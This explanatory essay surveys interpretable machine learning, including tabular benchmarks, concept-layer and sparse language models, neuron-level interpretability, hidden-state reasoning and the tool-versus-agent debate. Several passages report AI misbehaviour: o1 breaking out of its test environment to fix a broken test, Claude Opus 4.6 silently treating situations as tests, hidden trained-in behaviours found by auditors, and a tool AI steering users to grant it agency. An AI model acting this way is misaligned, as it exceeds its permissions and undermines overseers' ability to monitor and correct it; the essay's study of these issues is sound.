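*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real tables. Nine methods predicted a number, such as a price, on 137 tables, and seven sorted cases into two classes on the other 79. The team tuned each method separately for each table and limited decision trees to six levels of questions, because deeper trees become hard to read.

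EBMs ranked first at predicting numbers. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and plain linear models did worst. Symbolic regression did less well on tables with many rows, probably because the procedure kept the formulas too short. On the two-class tables, EBMs had a slight advantage and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods were hard to tell apart. No measured property of a table reliably predicted which method would do best, so a developer has to try several.

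More flexible or more compact models took 10 to 100 times as long to train as simpler ones. For example, a method that searches for the best small tree took about 100 times as long as the standard tree method, and produced smaller but slightly less accurate trees. But each final training run was limited to 300 seconds on one processor core, and tuning to 100 minutes, so the computing is a small expense for most banks or hospitals, and probably a smaller one than the salaries of people who know how to build such models.

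All sixteen methods were interpretable, so Billa and colleagues' results can't show how much accuracy a developer loses by avoiding a black box. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) compares interpretable models with black boxes on eight two-class tables, including data on diabetes, heart disease, spam and wine. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a patient with diabetes, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

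Four kinds of black box had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. Out of every thousand pairs of one positive and one negative case, the black boxes correctly ranked about 17 more than the additive model did. The additive model had no terms for pairs of features, and Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions between features. An EBM with a few well-chosen pairwise terms might close part of the gap, but they didn't test one.

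They think their results count somewhat against Rudin's position. They used SHAP, a popular post-hoc method that divides each prediction into contributions from the features. They averaged these contributions into one curve per feature, added up the curves, and got an AUC of 0.895. In their view, a user can keep the black box's accuracy and still learn nearly as much as the additive model would show.

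That figure measures how well the curves predict what happened to the patients. Selbæk and Hammer also compared the curves with the black boxes' predictions, and across all 13 of their real tables, the curves accounted for only about 80% of the variation in those predictions. This may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which features matter in general, but not for a refused applicant, whose refusal may have depended on the other 20%. Rudin makes the same objection to any separate explanation, arguing that if it matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. Selbæk and Hammer accept that their numbers can't settle questions about auditing and appeals.

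### Tabular foundation models

A newer kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, has widened the gap. Developers train it in advance on many other tables. It then takes the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compares one such model, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of tables. The figures are average accuracies.

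| | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| TICL³, their own method | 85.6% | 87.7% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| CatBoost, a black box of many trees | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| EBM | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

EBMs came within a percentage point of CatBoost on three of the four collections, which fits Rudin's account. They trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training rows per table, so the gaps may differ on larger tables. Averages over hundreds of tables also don't show how large the gap is on the noisy, high-stakes problems Rudin has in mind.

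TICL³ is an attempt to keep most of the foundation model's accuracy in a form that people can read.

1. It fits one linear model to the foundation model's predictions for the whole table.
2. For each new case, it uses the foundation model's internal representation to find the 400 most similar training rows.
3. It fits a second linear model to the errors that the first one makes on those rows.
4. It adds the two models together, and the sum makes the prediction.

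The applicant can check the final addition, as she could with an EBM, but the network's choice of which calculation to do is still opaque. She can't learn why it rated those 400 people as similar to her, and a feature with a contribution of zero may still have affected which people it selected.

Eisenberg and colleagues ran artificial tests in which they knew which features determined each answer. TICL³ was also worse at identifying these features than LIME, a post-hoc method, applied to TabICLv2. This is a point in favour of explaining black boxes, at least for a scientist who wants to learn about the world rather than about the model.

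In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) split a neural network's internal activity into separate features, describe each feature with a short rule, and make the prediction a weighted sum of the features. They scored models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms.

How far a simple model falls behind depends heavily on the task. On a table of credit risks, logistic regression scored 0.701, XNNTab 0.700 and XGBoost, another black box of many trees, 0.716. On a table of hand gestures, logistic regression scored 0.224, XNNTab 0.634 and XGBoost 0.638.

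XNNTab's predictions are harder to read than the description suggests. A spam decision involves about three active features on average, but a decision about forest cover involves 115. XNNTab is also only partly interpretable by design, because the features compute the output but people read rules that describe those features after the fact. On the spam table, each rule covers only 31% to 56% of the e-mails that strongly activate its feature.

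### Readable but secret

According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that it would be an interpretable model if its owner published it. COMPAS is opaque to defendants because it is a trade secret, and a company could also keep a three-rule list secret.

Companies have a reason to do so, since few courts would pay for each use of a list that anyone can copy. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models they release publicly. She also proposes banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

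Companies sometimes defend secrecy by arguing that people would game a published model. Rudin replies that a well-designed credit score should improve only when someone becomes a better credit risk. This reply is less convincing for fraud detection, where a criminal who knows the rules can change his behaviour just enough to avoid being caught.

### Images, language and code

The columns of a table usually have names before anyone trains a model. But a photograph is a grid of perhaps a million brightness values, and each means little alone, so a curve for each pixel would explain little.

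The meaning of a word depends on the words around it. An additive model might learn negative contributions for "not" and "bad", and then rate a film that a reviewer called "not bad" as terrible. Adding a term for the pair would fix this phrase, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 1.25 billion pairs, and "not at all bad" needs more than a pair. In a computer program, one wrong character can change what thousands of other lines do. The comparisons on tables are therefore very weak evidence about whether a language model could be readable.

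For images, Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network adds up the similarities to reach its answer. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. A person can see which parts matched, but ordinary unreadable layers still do the matching, just as they detect the concepts in a concept-bottleneck network.

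## Language models built to be interpretable, and what can be read in ordinary ones

The numbers inside a language model have no names, so developers who want a readable model have to supply names or build a network simple enough for people to work out what the numbers mean. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) sort such designs into five families in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. One uses only operations with a clear mathematical meaning, like the curves of an additive model. The others tie internal quantities to named concepts, keep different kinds of information in separate parts of the network's internal state, divide the network into modules that handle different inputs, or push most of the network to stay inactive. Each family has drawbacks. For example, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks consist of curves that people can plot, but large ones are slow and unstable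 to train.

Two designs show the trade-offs in detail. The company Guide Labs put a layer of named concepts on top of a fairly large language model, and researchers at OpenAI trained very small models in which nearly all the connections are missing.

### Concept bottlenecks

In a concept bottleneck, one part of the network turns the input into scores for named concepts, and another part makes the prediction from those scores alone. A model that grades arthritis from X-rays might first score "narrowed joint" and "bone spur", then add up the scores. A doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur can correct that score, which changes the grade.

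A strict bottleneck loses everything that the list of concepts leaves out. Developers often add a side channel that carries this unnamed information past the concepts to the output. The survey still counts such models as interpretable by design, but notes that they gain ability while their explanations match their calculations less closely.

A score can also carry information that its name doesn't cover. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the Guide Labs team's account of its own model, gives the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. Someone who changed that score would see the predicted effect on the output without realizing that they had also changed information about gender.

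Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, attached concept layers to existing language models. The modified models detected abusive comments about as accurately as an ordinary model, but were less accurate at recognising fine-grained emotions. In the task closest to what a chatbot does, choosing a missing verb from the model's entire vocabulary, the version without concepts ranked the words better.

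Their model learned its concepts without labels, and a language model helped name them afterwards. They warn that such names can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak. To test whether the model used its concepts, they removed the ones that most supported a prediction and compared the effect with removing the same number at random. This test can show that a concept matters to the output even if nobody has named it correctly.

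### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters. Before training it, the team needed a list of concepts covering everything people write about, but no suitable list existed.

1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages with words and phrases, which produced about 14 million different tags.
2. An algorithm grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up together. The team threw out about 17,000 clusters that didn't hang together.
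3. A language model named the remaining clusters and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts.
4. A smaller model, trained on these labels, then marked the concepts in about 1.5 trillion tokens of training text.

The team also asked nine annotators to look at the words most strongly associated with a sample of 100 concepts. In 55% of their responses, the annotators judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17% that the words were incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5 for fit, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. The names seem to fit well, but some of the concepts are vague.

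Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills them in, beginning with the one it can predict most confidently, rather than writing strictly from left to right. The concept layer doesn't depend on this design, and the team also tested the layer on left-to-right models.

For each position in the text, a transformer produces a hidden state, h, which is a long list of numbers. An ordinary model calculates the logit of a token y as h · W_y, where W_y is a list of weights for that token and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Steerling first splits the hidden state into three parts:

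h = k + u + ε.

Here k is the sum of the known concepts, each multiplied by how active it is. The second part, u, is the same for about 101,000 further concepts that the model discovers during training, and ε is the remainder. Because the last step consists only of multiplication and addition, the logit splits in the same way:

logit of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y.

The first two terms can each be split further into one number per concept. Suppose the text so far is "The court dismissed the", and the logit of "appeal" is 6.0. A concept for appeal procedure might contribute 2.5 of this, one for formal legal writing 1.0, the discovered concepts 1.8 and the remainder 0.7. A reader can check the addition, as the loan applicant could with an additive model.

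After a second round of training, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts can contribute to each token. A 500-token answer can still have up to 80,000 contributions, so the team adds up each concept's contributions over each passage and ranks the concepts by their totals.

### The price of the concept layer

To measure how much the layer harms performance, Madsen and colleagues trained left-to-right and diffusion models, with and without it, across three orders of magnitude of compute. For each kind, they used four compute budgets and four to six model sizes per budget. They then took the lowest loss at each budget, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and fitted the curve loss = a × C^α. Here C is compute, and a more negative α means that loss falls faster as compute increases.

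| | α without concepts | α with concepts | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% without, 15% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% without, 15% with |

The models with concepts improved slightly faster with size than those without. They would have improved more slowly if the layer had held larger models back more. Madsen and colleagues don't take the faster improvement as a sign that concepts help. The list of concepts has the same length in every model, so the layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million, which holds the smallest models back, but about 4% at 8 billion. The researchers conclude that the layer adds a small, fixed overhead. The curves support the slightly weaker claim that the overhead didn't grow within the range tested.

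They also used the small models to forecast Steerling's loss. The better of two forecasts was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so the full-size model did a little worse than forecast.

The team reports that Steerling's benchmark scores come within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| | Base model, seven tests | After instruction training, six tests |
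|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The six other base models average 57.8. Steerling scores about 11% below that average and 23% below the best of the six. After instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests instead of just continuing text, it scores 26% below the average of the other five. The "within 10%" figure therefore reflects the more favorable of the two comparisons.

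Neither comparison isolates how much interpretability reduces performance, since Steerling also had less training. Some of its weaknesses came from mistakes unrelated to concepts. The team blanked out too much of the text late in training, which hurt general knowledge, and used too little mathematics and code. After the second round of training, with better data, its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 14.0% to 44.4%. A cleaner measurement would need a model with the same size, data and training as Steerling but no concept layer. The small models had such counterparts, so they are better evidence of this effect than the benchmark table, although they are less informative about large models.

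### What the concepts leave unexplained

Steerling is interpretable by design only in its last step, much like the bird classifiers that compare parts of photographs. The transformer beneath the concept layer is as hard to read as any other. A reader may learn that a concept for appeal procedure made "appeal" more likely, but not how the network recognised that the text was about an appeal. Madsen and colleagues write that they "do not claim that the entire model is human-understandable".

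The split is also exact by definition, because the remainder is whatever the concepts leave over. The three parts would add up to the original hidden state even if every concept were nonsense. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large remainder would make the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To prevent this, they switched the remainder off at random during training so that the model could not depend on it too much.

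In the base model, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to a logit. This figure includes the discovered concepts, which had no names when training began, and ignores plus and minus signs. Suppose the known concepts contribute +3.0, the discovered ones −2.0 and the remainder +0.7. The concepts then account for 88% by this measure (5.0 / 5.7), but the logit is 1.7, and the remainder supplies 41% of it. When two tokens are nearly tied, even a small remainder can change which one scores higher. When the team removed the remainder altogether, the model lost so much ability that they put it back.

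In a short forum post titled *Steerling-8B*, a sceptical reader raises the separate objection that Guide Labs' training, which makes the model's concept scores agree with labels, might make the model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The design partly answers this objection, because deleting one concept's term changes the logit by exactly the value of that term if everything else is held fixed, including the remainder, which would otherwise compensate. This doesn't show that the concept's name is right. When a language model rated how well each concept's name matches the tokens the concept promotes, the average was 3.77 out of 5.

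Steering gives more direct evidence. The team added a concept's list of numbers to the hidden state in the middle of the network to see whether the text would turn to that concept. In the first version of Steerling, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the team steered. For the rest, steering often worked, but the writing got worse. On a scale from 0 to 2, quality averaged 0.97 with steering and 1.59 when the team asked for the concept in the prompt. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such additions in training. After the model was trained with them, the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25. Still, a model that already used these concepts throughout its calculation would presumably have needed less of this training.

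In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found, in ordinary models, a single list of numbers that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also found pairs of lists that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. Steerling's final sum is still linear, because its designers made it so, but a direction with one clear meaning there may have another in the layers below.

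Guide Labs has a commercial interest in these results because it offers Steerling to users through a product called Clarity. Its team also designed most of the measurements, but it has released the model, so outsiders can repeat those measurements.

### Transformers with most connections removed

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make the calculation itself readable instead of adding a readable layer at the end. In an ordinary transformer nearly every weight is non-zero, so each unit affects many others. The team trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They started with a full network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

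They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, meaning the smallest set of parts that can do the task when every other part is frozen at its average value. In one task, the model has to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections.

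1. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark.
2. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
3. Later in the network, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, uses the first unit to find the opening mark.
4. It copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value selects the matching mark.

Understanding another circuit let the team predict a mistake. The model decides whether to close a list of lists with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. The researchers reasoned that the extra tokens in a long list would dilute the average and make the model choose wrongly. It did, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

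Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. That is progress compared with ARC's 432-parameter network, which remained hard to explain despite substantial effort, but the two groups had different standards. ARC wanted to account for a whole network's accuracy, while Gao and colleagues explained one narrow task at a time without accounting for the rest of the network.

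Removing more weights makes the circuits simpler and the model worse at predicting text. A larger network with the same number of non-zero weights does better on both, so the trade-off isn't fixed. But the team found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing the simplicity. The team calls the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and thinks they will probably never match the most capable ones. Part of the inefficiency is that a chip that multiplies whole tables of numbers, zeros included, does about a thousand multiplications for every non-zero weight.

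Using such a model as a stand-in for studying an ordinary one might take fewer resources. The team trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with translators between the two at each layer, so that researchers could learn about the original by studying the sparse copy. Those results are preliminary, and an explanation obtained this way would again be post-hoc.

### Reading the neurons of ordinary models

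Researchers in both projects assume that ordinary networks are too tangled to read directly. For years the main evidence was that single neurons, the units inside a network's layers, respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a well-known image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. Researchers therefore often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-describe the first network's activity as a mixture of simpler features. But Madsen and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on the same model found different features when they started from different random values.

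Several groups argued in 2026 that the neurons themselves are more readable than this suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They looked for a small set of neurons that could do this while the others stayed frozen at their average values, and scored each set by its faithfulness:

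(preference with the set − preference with all frozen) / (preference of the full model − preference with all frozen).

Suppose the full model gives "have" a logit 4.0 higher than "has". If the gap is 3.9 with the set alone and 0 with every neuron frozen, the faithfulness is 0.975. About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score.

Earlier researchers had found neurons much less useful, partly because they studied the combined output of a layer, in which the neurons' contributions are already mixed. When Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before the mixing, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, neurons then worked as well as an autoencoder's features. In another test, the model had to name the capital of the state that a given city is in. Small groups of neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing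 their activity changed the answer.

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, goes further in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the field misread its early evidence. Researchers had once found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of the image network InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If this holds up, much of that network's opacity was a side effect of design decisions made without readability in mind. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

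Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a compatible result by studying what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in a Llama model that becomes active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread across more neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

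A model's answer can be hard to read even if each of its neurons is readable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also describe neurons as sparse: only a few matter at a time. When they kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of one model used for each token, its loss rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token. So a full account of one token gets longer as models grow, even though it covers a smaller share of the network.

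*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long review by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), warns that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. It lists incompleteness and scalability among the open problems, and false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. All three apply to the neuron studies. Two hundred neurons explain how Llama chooses between "has" and "have", but not why it recommends one medicine over another. Someone who has seen a neat circuit for grammar may easily overestimate how much of the model is understood.

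Partial understanding is enough for some purposes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons could detect harmful text. They used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to choose the neurons. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden.

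How opaque an ordinary language model is therefore depends largely on who is examining it. A researcher with the weights and a few days can sometimes find out why a model chose one word over another. A customer who can only type into a chat window can't, and even the researcher can't fully explain how the model produced a long answer. These studies are evidence against the premise that nobody can find meaning in quantities that nobody assigned a meaning to, but they don't show that an explanation short enough to read can cover everything that matters in a large model.

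### Reasoning in words or in hidden states

Most people who want to know why a model gave an answer read the steps that reasoning models write out before answering, rather than looking at neurons. Writing these steps in words is a design choice. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and its hidden state is a list of the same length, so a developer could feed the hidden state straight back in as the next input instead of a token. The model would then go through many steps without writing anything.

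It is tempting to build models that pass hidden states from one step to the next instead of tokens, because hidden states can hold far more information. A token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has room for more than 65,000. Such a model might get more done in each step, but it would leave no readable record of those steps.

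A model's written working is worth keeping only to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model can write plausible reasons and reach its answer in some other way, because ordinary training doesn't ensure that the two match. But each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an investigator can change the working and see whether the answer changes. If a model writes that 17 × 24 is 408, she can change the number to 418 and let the model continue. If the final answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that line. The forum post's worry about Steerling applies here too, because a developer who rewards reassuring working may get more of it without any change in how the model reaches its answers.

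Written reasoning also leaves things out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another's hidden states in ordinary language, and a third to rebuild the hidden states from the descriptions. When Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without writing that it did. Other methods supported the finding. But the training rewarded descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, whether or not they were true. If developers moved reasoning from words into hidden states, investigators would have to rely on descriptions like these, with no written reasoning to check them against.

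## Arguments over whether highly capable AI must be an agent

Opacity matters less if a system only gives advice and a person decides what to do with it. Since at least 2012, people have argued about whether a highly capable AI could remain only an adviser. In these arguments, an agent is usually a system that chooses actions for their expected results and then carries them out, which is more than a model running in a loop with tools.

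### Karnofsky's tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky proposed that developers build "tool AI" instead of agents. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a non-profit working on how to give a superhuman AI safe goals. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one to a driver, who can reject it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car.

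His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. An intelligent system considers possible actions and scores them before it carries any of them out.
2. If programmers can separate the scoring from the carrying out, they can make the program display its options and scores instead of acting.
3. They can do this with practically all existing software.
4. Therefore, a highly capable AI can probably be a tool.

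If this is right, even very capable systems need not be agents. Karnofsky was "not highly confident" about the first premise, and he allowed for exceptions, such as a copy of a human mind that nobody understands. Language models are also an awkward case, because no programmer wrote a separable scoring step. But the harness that carries out a model's requests is separate from the model, and a developer who removes the harness's power to act has a tool. The developer still can't see the reasoning behind the tool's advice, which Karnofsky expected to be transparent.

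Karnofsky also answered three objections. Some said an AI has to act to gather data. He replied that a tool could take its data as fixed and list what else a person might collect. Others thought AI would come from programs that rewrite themselves and become agents as a result. He replied that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and leave a new tool. The third objection was that some teams would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He said the remedy was security against those teams. This objection is about what people would choose, so it doesn't show that capable AI has to be an agent.

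*Tools want to become agents* raises the subtler problem that a tool may recommend its own use as an agent. Suppose a manager asks an AI tool for the best plan to cut costs with the company's resources. These include the AI, so the best plan may be to put it in charge of purchasing. The manager can refuse, or ask for plans that leave the AI out, so the tool hasn't made itself an agent, but she has more reason to agree the more she trusts its advice.

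In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, renamed Karnofsky's proposal a "planning Oracle". An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. A commenter under Karnofsky's post explained that driving directions are easy to judge, but someone who follows a long, complicated plan without understanding it could help bring about something she would never have approved. Tool AI therefore keeps people in control only to the extent that they can judge its advice.

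### Gwern's reply

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents for two reasons, one of which is economic.

1. People want results, not advice. They want to be at their destination, not to know the way there.
2. A person who has to approve each step slows the whole process down.
3. As the software gets faster and better, this delay matters more.
4. Therefore, people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools.

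The second premise follows from a formula. If a person takes a share h of the total time, and the software's part becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s) times as fast. That can never exceed 1/h. At a trading firm where human approval takes half the time, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the whole process.

People can also make the results worse. In chess played by teams of people and engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from the opposing human's mistakes, including slips of the mouse.

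This argument supports the claim that competition selects for agency, but it gives no reason to think a capable tool is impossible. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow the shift toward agents. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post described the same pressure arising without competition. Once a program answers a question reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible.

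Gwern's second argument is that agents will also be better at thinking.

1. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can choose not to act.
2. Learning and reasoning involve many choices, such as which examples to study, how long to compute and which sources to consult.
3. A system that learns to make these choices well gets better results than one that can't make them.
4. Therefore, the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool, and probably more so.

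For the third premise, suppose a program has to find a hidden cut-off between 0 and 1,000 from examples, each of which shows whether one number is above or below it. If the program can choose the numbers, it can halve the range each time and find the cut-off to within one unit after ten examples. With randomly chosen numbers, it would need on the order of a thousand. Gwern's main example from AI is AlphaGo, a Go program that reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

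Gwern says the first premise holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and enough time to benefit from its experiments. With a limited budget, it could end up worse than a tool trained on the same data. Gwern also concedes that these methods are harder to implement and can take much more computing power.

A bigger problem is that Gwern's argument uses "action" in more than one sense. Gwern counts it as an action when a network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others, which every transformer does. By that standard, a chatbot that can only write text takes many actions, even though it can't send an e-mail or spend money. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself on a simulated board, but the finished program could still just suggest moves to a person. Gwern's examples are good evidence that a system learns better when it can make choices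 during training, but much weaker evidence that the finished system has to act without a person's approval. Some tasks do seem to need action in the world, such as finding out how a real machine responds to new settings. A tool could suggest each experiment to an engineer, but it would learn more slowly.

### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler thought both sides were too attached to the idea of one very capable machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed an alternative he called comprehensive AI services. His slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, set out the argument in short steps.

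1. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks.
2. Research and development also consists of tasks, which AI can automate.
3. Automating them speeds up the development of further AI systems, including systems that build new services on request.
4. Therefore, AI could come to perform any task people want done, without any single system that pursues goals of its own across all of them.

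A translation service could be far better than any human translator and draw on broad knowledge of the world, yet still do nothing but translate. Drexler describes agents as one kind of product that people may order, not a "natural or necessary engine of progress". He also argued that competition gives people little incentive to hand over strategic decisions to AI. A company might automate its accounts and deliveries while its directors still decide which markets to enter.

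If Drexler is right, a collection of systems can have general ability while each system stays within its task. Broad agency would then be a design choice, and perhaps not even the cheaper one. This view is partly compatible with Gwern's, since a delivery service could be an agent within narrow limits. They disagree about whether rivals would push people to widen those limits. Drexler also warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, and calls for more study of how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging in a collection of services.

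Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his model still fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had expected. The fit is only partial, because one language model can translate, write programs and plan a holiday. Its limits now come from the software around it rather than from what it has learned, and someone can change that software in an afternoon.

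### Coherence and utility functions

Another argument is that rationality implies agency. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny for each swap to something she prefers. Starting with the apple, she swaps it for the cherry, then the banana, then the apple again, losing three pennies and gaining nothing. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, calls this a dominated strategy, because some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

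John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy a few conditions, one of which rules out such circles, acts as if maximising expected utility. There is a function u that gives each outcome a number, and the person chooses the option with the highest value of

Σ p_i × u(x_i),

where p_i is the probability of outcome x_i. Some people concluded that a highly intelligent AI would not let others exploit it, would therefore maximise a utility function, and would therefore pursue goals.

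Rohin Shah objected to the last step because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a function that gives 1 to the exact history in which it twitches as it did and 0 to every other history. Not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't show that a system has goals in the ordinary sense. Karnofsky had made the same point in passing about Google Maps, and Drexler notes in his report that even trivial agents can meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

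Shah's critics mostly accept this logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directedness. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is still a pressure toward goal-directedness. For example, a system that already cares about outcomes but has conflicting preferences could get more of what it wants by removing a conflict, and it would then pursue its remaining preferences more consistently.

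That explanation starts from a system that cares about outcomes, which is what the original argument was supposed to prove. Even the fruit example assumes that the woman cares about her fruit and her money. If she enjoys swapping, paying three pennies for three swaps isn't a mistake. The theorem would constrain an AI's behaviour much more if the AI's utility depended only on something simple, such as the balance of a bank account, but the theorem doesn't require this. So these arguments don't prove that a highly capable AI must be an agent.

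The claim may still be true of systems produced by present training methods. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites a case where OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is evidence that such training can produce persistence nobody asked for. But o1 could do this only because its testers let it run commands, and one case can't show that every way of making a system capable would have the same effect.

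### The three pillars of agency

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to develop capable AI that is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Bengio now directs research at LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build it. According to LawZero's *Research* page, agency rests on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

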